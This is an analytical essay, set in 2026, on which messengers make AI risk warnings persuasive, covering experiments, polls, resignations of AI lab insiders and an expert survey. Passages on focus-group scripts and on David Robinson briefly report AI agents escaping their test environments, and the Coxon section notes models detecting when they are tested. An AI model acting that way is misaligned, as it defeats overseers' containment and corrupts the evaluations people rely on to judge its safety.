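For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI helps the environment, for example by making buildings more energy-efficient. Two others read that it harms the environment by using enormous amounts of electricity. In each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a news outlet. A control group read nothing. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

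Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a news outlet. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points from a scientist and 30.4 from a news outlet. Changing the messenger shifted the average rating by at most 2 points, compared with around 50 for changing the text.

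The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of the other outcomes. People who read the positive text were somewhat more interested in an AI-enabled refrigerator if the text came from a scientist (p = 0.036). With 14 or so outcomes, one such difference could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which four kinds of messenger did equally well but the content of the message made a substantial difference.

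These results are a warning against relying on trust surveys, but they don't show that messengers never matter. The scientist presented their own findings and the news outlet reported scientists' findings, so both versions drew on scientific authority. Neither messenger had an obvious financial interest in the answer. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 430 people, only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations or more between two groups. And people reading about electricity use can accept the facts without much trust in the messenger, whereas accepting a forecast that AI could kill everyone takes more trust.

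In a side result more relevant to warnings, the negative texts lowered participants' expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although the texts were only about the environment. Criticism of AI on one subject can evidently make people more pessimistic about AI in general, whoever the critic is.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a Chinese experiment with a wider range of messengers. In April 2026, 635 adults each saw a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The post came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science influencer. The risk was one that Zhang calls either "visible" or "invisible", which makes 12 combinations of source and risk. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds. They rated how credible it was and how much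 they feared AI, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing it.

Zhang has published the data, but no paper on the results seems to have appeared yet. Each source had about 106 readers, so a comparison of two sources could reliably detect only differences of about 0.39 standard deviations or more. That may be enough to detect a difference between an AI company and a group of scientists, but probably not between scientists and traditional media. The results also may not apply in other countries. According to a 2025 Stanford report cited by Axios, more than 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese government is also a very different messenger from an American agency.

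No published experiment appears to have randomly shown people the same extinction warning under different names. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys used different videos and articles for different speakers, and Kestin and Soares studied only one speaker. The largest recent experiment on AI warnings varied the danger rather than the speaker. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes this trial, in which Social Change Lab, a British research group, compared 3,467 adults' willingness to act on different AI harms in March 2026. The original plan, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. Using the same design with one fixed text under different names would test the messenger's effect at little extra cost.

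Until someone runs that experiment, we have to rely on evidence from other subjects. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by the psychologist Zakary Tormala, who told some people that a message came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People were more open to a policy position they opposed when they thought an AI had presented it, partly because they believed an AI has no intention of persuading anyone. That belief may be wrong, and people could easily stop holding it when the subject is AI itself. But the result suggests that listeners resist a messenger who seems to want something from them, which is the main problem facing the heads of AI companies.

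### The suspicion that company leaders' warnings are marketing

Company leaders have an advantage over professors because they can see unreleased systems and internal test results. Manufacturers also rarely call their own products dangerous. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Almost nobody would see that warning as an attempt to sell more planes.

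Many people suspect that AI companies warn about catastrophe out of self-interest. The simplest version of this suspicion is that frightening forecasts attract investors. Axios adds that such talk reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely. Dario Amodei, for example, has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI, with strong safeguards, before less careful competitors do. His company, Anthropic, raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion.

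The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that well-funded political groups were calling people in AI safety "doomers" and accusing them of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Rules that are expensive to comply with could give a large company that has already invested in safety an advantage over its rivals. Anthropic's early investors included some of the AI safety movement's biggest donors, which makes the accusation easier to believe. The company says it wants more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself.

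The accusers have interests too, since their groups' backers include Meta and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic and could save money if regulation stays light. OpenAI's position is especially confusing for the public because its chief executive signed the extinction statement, but the company has backed groups that mock people who worry about catastrophe.

There are also good reasons to doubt that marketing explains most of the warnings. The warnings may please investors, but they alarm customers and voters. Axios cites a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and several AI chief executives told the outlet they were nervous about a movement to ban AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that company leaders were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public." Warnings can also lead to regulation that the companies don't want. And companies' interests can't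 explain similar warnings from people with no AI product to sell, such as Bengio.

A company leader can also be sincere and still profit from a warning. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone might start a company in the hope of making the technology safer, then find that talking about the danger helps to raise money. The warning can then be both honest and marketing. The leader's motives affect how much weight listeners should give to their word, but not whether the claim is true.

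Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for POLITICO in September 2026. About half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% said the leaders were marketing their products by making them sound more powerful or important.

In the same poll, 17% of respondents said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw little or no risk. The share who saw at least a moderate risk was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who voted for Donald Trump, although Trump has played down such fears. The two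 groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain."

Many people evidently worry about extinction without relying on company leaders. If 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk and about half think the leaders are sincere, then at least 13% see the risk without calling the leaders sincere. The real figure is probably higher, because some people who think the leaders are sincere also think they're wrong. Among people who see the risk and think the leaders are sincere, the poll can't show which belief came first. Hearing an executive they trust may make people more worried, or people who already worry may find the executive more believable.

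Public First interviewed people from September 13 to 15, shortly after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Between the resignation and the interviews, Amodei called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Proposing to slow down their own companies may have helped the leaders' reputation by making them sound less like salesmen. But without results for the same question from an earlier month, we can't tell whether the share of people who suspected marketing had previously been higher than 26%.

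In the poll, 48% of respondents said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%. The two groups differed by 14 points on the pause but only 10 on the risk, so some of the disagreement was about what to do rather than how dangerous AI is.

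### Company leaders' warnings compared with a real incident

The best evidence on how conservatives and liberals respond to company leaders comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes two rounds held in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part. Engagious wanted to find an argument for AI regulation that would appeal to both conservatives and liberals.

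The first-round script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The difference fits older polling on trust in AI companies. Fudzilla's *AI firms lose trust* (2024) reports Edelman figures from early 2024 in which 38% of Democrats trusted such companies, compared with 24% of Republicans.

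Before the second round, news broke that an AI model had escaped the environment meant to contain it. Engagious replaced the three leaders in the script with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

We can't conclude from these tests that incidents persuade people and executives don't, because Engagious changed several things at once. The new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made skeptics less resistant. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which participants liked much better, and this could have made them more receptive. Removing the leaders may have helped by itself, if participants disliked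 any of them.

The focus groups were also small, and Engagious didn't randomly assign people to scripts. A few talkative skeptics in July could have made the first script look worse than it was, especially since participants heard each other's opinions. The finding that conservatives and liberals reacted differently to company leaders has the same weakness, though both sides at least heard the same script.

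Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly giving people one of four scripts, with the leaders' warnings, the incident, both or neither. They would then know whether the incident works better than the warnings and whether adding the warnings to it helps or hurts. They would need about 1,600 people for each script to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between its effects on liberals and conservatives. Focus groups can't replace an experiment of that size, but they are a good way to find ideas worth testing in one.

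The idea is plausible. In the first round, listeners had only the leaders' word that AI could become dangerous, so anyone who distrusted the leaders had no reason to be persuaded. A description of something that has already happened gives listeners evidence they can judge for themselves. In the terms that Petty and colleagues used, the second script relied more on argument and less on the source. But it didn't show that AI could cause extinction, because a model escaping its test environment falls far short of killing everyone. A horrified audience may not notice how much of the argument is missing.

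Engagious also tested an optimistic script arguing against regulation, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and economic growth. So the groups were skeptical of grand predictions about AI, both good and bad. They also supported specific regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates of regulation may not need to persuade people about extinction first.

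### Which messenger for which audience

For a general audience, a university scientist is the safest choice. Academics rank highest in trust surveys in the United States and elsewhere, and people are less likely to suspect them of marketing than they are to suspect executives. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues suggests that this advantage may be small in practice. But a scientist is unlikely to do worse than the alternatives, so an organization with several willing speakers loses nothing by putting the scientist first.

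Journalists are a better choice than their middling trust ratings suggest, as long as they report what scientists have found. In the environmental experiment, a news outlet that reported scientists' findings did as well as a scientist. Few people hear from scientists directly. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the top sources of information on AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators. A researcher with an hour to spare could probably reach more people by briefing a reporter than by writing an article, with little loss in persuasiveness. Nobody seems to have tested how persuasive journalists are when they give their own opinions about extinction.

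Whether officials make good messengers depends on which officials they are and what they are asked to do. Government leaders came last in Edelman's survey, but Bryson Gillette's respondents trusted international bodies second only to university researchers. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, they also put national regulators near the top, ahead of the companies. People may want the government to control a technology without wanting to learn about it from politicians. A regulator that publishes test results is probably a better messenger than an elected official such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence and whose party affiliation will put off part of the audience. But conservatives in the Engagious groups mistrusted bureaucracy, and one liberal woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

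Company leaders seem best suited to liberal audiences and people who know little about AI. They are also the obvious choice for describing what their own systems did in a test, where inside knowledge matters most. A leader who talks about extinction should expect a large minority to take the warning as a sales pitch, but can reduce that suspicion by saying what the company would lose if people acted on it.

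Executives appear to be poor messengers for conservatives, but most conservatives don't reject the warning itself, since 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The best messenger for them is probably a scientist who describes a documented incident. With liberals, a scientist's connection to AI may be a slight handicap, because liberals rate AI scientists well below scientists in general. Adding a respected scientist from another field who has examined the evidence could help.

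Changing the messenger may do little to persuade the one in five Americans who trust nobody. The most promising approach is to describe something that has already happened and been confirmed by several independent sources, including the company responsible, which had an incentive to keep it quiet.

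## Judging the effect of insiders who resign or speak against their employer

A company that admits to a safety failure is easy to believe because the admission hurts it, and an employee's warning can gain credibility in the same way. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

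Coxon is an insider, someone who works or recently worked at a company building advanced AI. Insiders defect when they resign in protest or publicly speak against their employer's interest. A defection can persuade people more or less than it should, so it helps to look at how audiences react to defections before asking how much evidence they provide.

### Why speaking against one's own interest persuades

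People who hear a claim tend to ask whether the speaker has good evidence for it or would gain something if others believed it. The psychologist Harold Kelley argued in the late 1960s and early 1970s that listeners weigh these explanations against each other. They give less credit to the evidence when they can see an incentive to make the claim, and they see evidence as the most likely explanation when the speaker had an incentive not to make it.

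Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) tested this idea in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Participants read an interview in which either a habitual criminal or a respected public official argued for giving prosecutors and courts more power or less. When the criminal argued for less, he persuaded hardly anyone, and opinion even moved slightly the other way. When he argued for more, he was about as persuasive as the official. The criminal had the same bad reputation in both versions, so credibility must depend partly on what a speaker is arguing for.

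Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites the experiment as evidence that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain. The criminal also had something to lose, which is a stronger reason to believe him. A professor who warns about AI may have little to gain, but an employee who resigns over it gives up a salary. Audiences should still be careful, because a speaker can pretend to have nothing to gain. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes agencies that pay writers to pose online as delighted customers and make deliberate typing errors.

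*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) distinguishes two suspicions that listeners can have about a speaker. They may suspect that the speaker's background has given him or her a one-sided view of the facts ("knowledge bias"), or that the speaker knows the facts but won't state them honestly to a particular audience ("reporting bias").

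Students at the University of Massachusetts read a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Eagly and colleagues varied whether the candidate had a business or an environmentalist background, and whether his audience supported the company or the environment. The speech persuaded more students, and seemed less biased, when it contradicted what they expected from his background or audience. Students who thought the candidate was telling an audience what it wanted to hear also doubted his sincerity. They had less reason to doubt it when only his background suggested bias, because a person can hold a one-sided view sincerely.

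A resignation mainly reduces suspicion of reporting bias. Employees have reasons to keep quiet about danger, including their pay, shares and friends at work, and most of those reasons weaken once they leave. But a resignation doesn't remove knowledge bias. A researcher who has spent years among people who worry about extinction may honestly report a one-sided view.

Politicians who contradict their party are persuasive for similar reasons. Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, studied the false rumor that Barack Obama's health reform would set up "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. A denial was most effective when it came from a Republican, whose party opposed the reform. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting Misinformation About Climate Change*, also found that corrections were most effective when they came from Republicans who affirmed the scientific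 consensus. The Republican's denial of the rumor worked on Democrats too, so readers' trust in their own party can't be the only explanation.

Experiments on whistleblowers are less helpful, because most test when employees will report wrongdoing rather than when outsiders will believe the report. Research on juries is a closer parallel. *The Effects of Accomplice Witnesses and Jailhouse Informants on Jury Decision Making* (Neuschatz et al., 2008) gave mock jurors a trial transcript. Guilty verdicts were more common when the transcript included testimony from an accomplice or a fellow prisoner that the defendant had confessed. Telling jurors that the witness was getting something in return, such as a lighter sentence, made no detectable difference. If people can overlook such an obvious reward, they may also overlook what an AI researcher has given up by resigning or speaking out.

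Apart from any sacrifice they made, speakers who have changed sides may persuade because their explanation of what changed their minds is itself an argument. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons et al., 2019), people watched videos of Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and later defended them. Lynas was more persuasive when he talked about changing his mind than when he only argued for the crops, seemingly because viewers found his arguments stronger, not because they found him more credible. An insider who resigns would therefore do well to describe the events that led to the decision, since the resignation alone may not be enough.

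### How much evidence a resignation provides

To work out how far a resignation ought to change someone's mind, we can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

new odds = prior odds × (chance of the resignation if the danger is high ÷ chance of the resignation if the danger is low)

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9, because the claim is true in one case for every nine in which it is false. The ratio in parentheses measures the strength of the evidence. If a researcher would be equally likely to resign whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the resignation should not change anyone's belief in the claim.

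Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is high and has been following one particular researcher. If the danger is high, the researcher has a 0.4% chance of resigning in protest this year. If the danger is low, the chance is 0.1%, since people sometimes resign in protest over dangers that aren't real. The researcher then resigns in protest, which is four times as likely if the danger is high, so the listener's odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31%.

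Suppose the listener knows only that at least one of a company's 1,000 employees has resigned in protest, and that each employee has the same chances of doing so as the researcher. If the danger is high, the chance of at least one resignation is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. If the danger is low, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, because somebody in a company that large will probably quit in protest even when there is little to worry about. The ratio is only about 1.55, so the listener's probability that the danger is high rises from 10% to about 15%.

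All of these rates are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The second calculation also assumes that the 1,000 employees decide independently of each other.

Most people who heard about Coxon didn't know his name until he resigned, so they learned roughly that somebody at a leading AI company had quit. They would have learned more if they had been following him for years, or if the person who quit had been Anthropic's chief executive. News reports make this easy to miss because they focus on one person and leave out the thousands of others whose resignations would have made the same headline.

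The same arithmetic can show why it matters what an insider gives up. Suppose the researcher's 0.4% consists of a 0.3% chance of resigning because of real signs of danger and a 0.1% chance of resigning for other reasons and calling it a protest. The other reasons might be exhaustion, a quarrel with a manager or a wish for attention. If the danger is low, only the 0.1% chance remains. The table shows how the result changes as these other reasons become less or more common.

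| Situation (invented rates) | Chance of resigning if danger is high | Chance if danger is low | Ratio | New probability, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.40% | 0.10% | 4 | 31% |
| Leaving costs money, which stops half of those with other reasons | 0.35% | 0.05% | 7 | 44% |
| Leaving brings fame, which triples the number with other reasons | 0.60% | 0.30% | 2 | 18% |

A sacrifice makes a resignation stronger evidence only if it mostly deters people who have other reasons to leave. If losing the money also stopped half of those who had seen real signs of danger, both chances would halve and the ratio would still be 4.

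### What the best-known insiders gave up and could know

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is the most famous of these cases, but the resignation itself was weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Hinton was 75 and told the BBC that it was time to retire. A man of that age might well retire whether or not AI is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. He also praised Google's conduct, so he was hardly defecting. His change of mind is better evidence, because he had spent his career developing the methods behind AI and had good reason to hope they were safe. He said he had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so.

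Daniel Kokotajlo took a large financial risk when he left OpenAI in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The *New York Times* put the value of his shares at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After an outcry in May, OpenAI said that it would not take back anyone's shares, so he lost nothing. His refusal is just as strong evidence of his sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he made the decision.

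In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of AI's dangers involve nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

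Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Readers can learn little from an anonymous signature about what the signer knows or risks. But the letter matters for judging people who didn't speak, because if former employees stand to lose their savings by criticizing a company, their silence is poor evidence that they think it is safe.

Coxon's financial sacrifice was real but partial. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). Coxon pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but it isn't clear which way they would bias him, because his warning could lower their value by encouraging regulation or raise it by making the technology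 sound powerful. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", so he wasn't simply promoting one at the other's expense.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, not three years as reported in Fortune's headline, which counted his time at OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that competitive pressure would make it cut corners. So no one should conclude from his resignation that he had uncovered a scandal. He did have direct experience of one troubling fact, that models often detect when someone is testing them.

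Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, and that private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to build such systems. He never called the safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His experience as an insider is relevant to the claim about pressure, but it gives him no more authority than any other citizen on who should decide.

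David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026, was in a better position to judge his employer. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. In *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that AI companies need the layered safeguards and slow planning of nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

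Robinson also called his former colleagues smart and hardworking, which makes a personal grudge less likely. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by saying it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. The company would have little reason to announce such improvements if its safeguards were already good enough, though its response doesn't settle whether Robinson was right about the culture.

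Robinson's resignation is strong evidence about how carefully OpenAI works and weaker evidence about extinction. Someone who writes safety reports sees whether people rush them. Whether a future system will kill everyone depends on facts that nobody inside the company has seen either. Robinson based part of his argument on incidents, public since the summer, in which AI agents escaped their test environments. A listener who was already more worried because of those incidents shouldn't count them again when he mentions them.

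Evan Hubinger spoke out while still working at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A day after Coxon's announcement, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc, he also wrote that Anthropic was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system.

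Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is more convincing than the 10%. A company that sells itself as the responsible choice can tolerate an employee saying that AI is dangerous, and some listeners will hear the number as marketing. It is much harder to see how Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, would benefit from the admission. Hubinger is also responsible for the work, so he would know whether there is a plan.

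Headlines nevertheless featured the number. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left the ten-year limit out of its title. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, also reported that Hubinger considered the current risks low, but people who saw only a headline could easily have thought he was describing the systems they use today.

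### Are insiders worried because of what they have seen?

Many insiders were worried about AI before they joined an AI company. People who think AI could end the world are more likely to look for jobs in AI safety, so safety teams have many of them. If such a person would be quick to resign whether or not the danger is high, the likelihood ratio falls toward 1, and the resignation is weaker evidence of danger.

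This objection is weaker for Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, than for someone on a safety team. It is stronger for Hubinger. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, defended the sincerity of Hubinger, his former manager, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. That is a good reply to anyone who accuses Hubinger of marketing, but it also shows that his worry didn't begin with anything he saw at Anthropic.

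Listeners can partly correct for this by asking how an insider's view has changed. A researcher who thought the risk was 10% in 2018 and still thinks so tells listeners little about current systems. One who joined a company unworried and left alarmed has probably learned something. It would be just as informative if a researcher who had long been worried became optimistic after seeing the company's safety work.

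It is harder to judge whether insiders resign to get attention. Coxon couldn't have known that more than 100 million people would see his posts, and he said he was leaving the industry, so he was at least not seeking a better job at a rival. But anyone who resigned after him knew that the press was interested. As the table above shows, such rewards make later resignations weaker evidence, even if everyone who resigns is sincere, because outsiders can't tell what motivates each person.

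Later statements are also less independent than they look. Hubinger was replying to Coxon. Benton had left Anthropic before Coxon did and had planned to explain his decision at some point, but he wrote in September because Coxon's resignation made him want to say more. Their statements still add some evidence because their knowledge and experience differ. But if one event prompts three people to speak, multiplying three likelihood ratios as if the statements were independent will exaggerate the evidence.

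### The colleagues who stay

Employees who stay at an AI company are evidence too. In the invented example, we would expect four of 1,000 employees to resign in protest if the danger is high and one if it is low. A listener who knows exactly how many did so can reach a result quite different from the earlier 15%.

| Protest resignations among 1,000 employees | Ratio | New probability, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
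| 1 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 8% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 4 | 12.8 | 59% |

We get these ratios by multiplying by 4 for each person who resigns and by 0.996 ÷ 0.999 for each person who stays. One colleague staying barely changes the odds, but 999 staying divides them by about 20. On these assumptions, hearing that exactly one person has resigned should make a listener less worried.

The listener rarely knows the exact number, because some people resign quietly and others may have signed agreements that keep them from explaining why. Assuming independence is an even bigger problem here than before. If employees all stay for the same reason, unrelated to safety, then 999 decisions to stay are much weaker evidence than 999 separate judgments.

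Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and had decided to make their own work as safe as they could, even if they thought things might spiral out of control. Benton wrote that many people he knew in safety research felt trapped, because if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. Someone who reasons like this will stay even if the danger is very high. Both men had left, so they may have overestimated how many of their colleagues secretly agreed with them.

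We don't have to rely on people who resign, because some who stay also speak out. Hubinger is one example, and so are the more than 1,300 employees who signed the July letter about slowing the automation of AI research. A listener who assumes that everyone who stays is confident in their employer would be wrong about many of those signers. An anonymous survey of all employees would be better evidence than any number of resignations, because it would also reach people who are neither brave nor alarmed enough to speak up.

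### Bengio's call to leave the companies

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked researchers to resign from frontier AI companies. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the people he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of getting the next model out. He rejected the claim that an American company has to build self-improving AI before China or a rival does, because he believes no country or company is ready to build it safely.

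Bengio wrote that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless, and that he changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out. His change of mind makes him a more informative witness than someone who has always been worried. His account also gives researchers a reason to distrust their own arguments for staying in their jobs, since a well-paid person who enjoys the work has an obvious motive to find those arguments convincing.

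The case for staying is still serious, and Bengio conceded part of it. People inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, and can use them to make AI safer. If the most careful researchers leave, the companies will probably keep building with less careful ones. Insiders who leave also stop learning about the newest systems, and their testimony soon goes out of date because the field changes every month. Because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, he could say with authority that it had no plan for superintelligence.

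Leaving also has advantages. Benton went to METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, and hopes to show that outside checks are possible. He argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. If he is right, a few experts may be more useful inspecting the companies from outside than working inside them. Whether an insider should leave probably depends on the person. Someone who can delay an unsafe launch should be slower to leave than someone whose research mainly helps a company look responsible.

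Bengio also has an interest in the matter. He needs staff for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design, though he gains no shares by recruiting people. His letter invites readers to join that kind of work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

If many researchers follow his advice, the public will find later resignations harder to interpret. A person who quits because of an open letter is reacting to an argument that anyone can read, and may have seen nothing alarming at work. The companies would also lose their most worried employees first, so opinion inside them would look calmer even though nothing had become safer and nobody had changed their mind.

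### How to test whether a resignation persuades

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether the person giving an AI warning had resigned. National polls from September 2026 can't isolate the effect of Coxon's resignation, because it came in the same weeks as other warnings and news about AI.

Researchers could run such an experiment without deceiving anyone by showing four groups the same passage from Coxon's announcement and varying how many true facts they add about him. The first group would read only that the author is an AI researcher. The second would also read that he resigned over his concerns, and the third that he did so two months before his shares vested. The fourth would read all of these facts and that he still owns shares in OpenAI. A fifth group, the control, would read something unrelated. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in total to detect a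 difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups, or 2,000 to detect a difference of 0.2.

Many participants will already have heard of Coxon. It would be better to ask them about this a few days before the experiment, in a list of questions about recent news, than to ask at the end and exclude anyone who recognized him. The details of his resignation would help people recognize him, so excluding people at the end would remove more from the groups that read those details and spoil the randomization.

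Researchers can't use this design to compare leaving with staying, because Coxon left. Comparing him with Hubinger, who stayed, wouldn't isolate the effect of leaving, because the two also differ in seniority, job and what they said. Researchers could instead describe an imaginary employee and tell participants that the case is hypothetical, although people may react less strongly to a person who doesn't exist.

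Following Eagly and colleagues, the researchers should ask separately whether the author is in a position to know the truth and whether he is telling it. If the lost shares raise only the rating of his honesty, companies could still answer an insider's warning by questioning how much the insider knew. The researchers could also tell a random half of each group how many of Coxon's colleagues stayed. If this doesn't change the answers, people are probably reacting to one person's story without considering how many others could have told it.

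The researchers should also question everyone again after a month. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the advantage of a trusted source had disappeared by then. People might remember a resignation longer than a name at the bottom of an article, because the resignation is part of the story. But they could also remember the warning and forget what the speaker gave up to make it.

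## Reporting agreement and disagreement among experts

When an insider resigns in protest, the public learns what one person thinks, but most AI researchers never resign in protest or talk to a reporter. Learning their opinions requires a large survey. AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, ran one in October 2023, and journalists and campaigners still quote the results.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent was asked one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows the median answer and the share of respondents who gave a high answer.

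| What respondents estimated the chance of | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the second answer should not be higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. As with the public, naming a specific cause seems to make a disaster feel more likely to researchers, which suggests that many of them had no firm number in mind.

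Kestin and Soares, who reused the first question for their Harvard event, report that the mean answer was 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because some researchers gave very high estimates.

When Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

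### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He objected in particular to questions that told researchers to assume machines would surpass humans at everything, because not all researchers expect this. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

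That objection applies to the question about good and bad outcomes, but the three questions in the table don't include the assumption, and their medians are no lower. His doubt that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk is harder to answer, because nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, similarly objected that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

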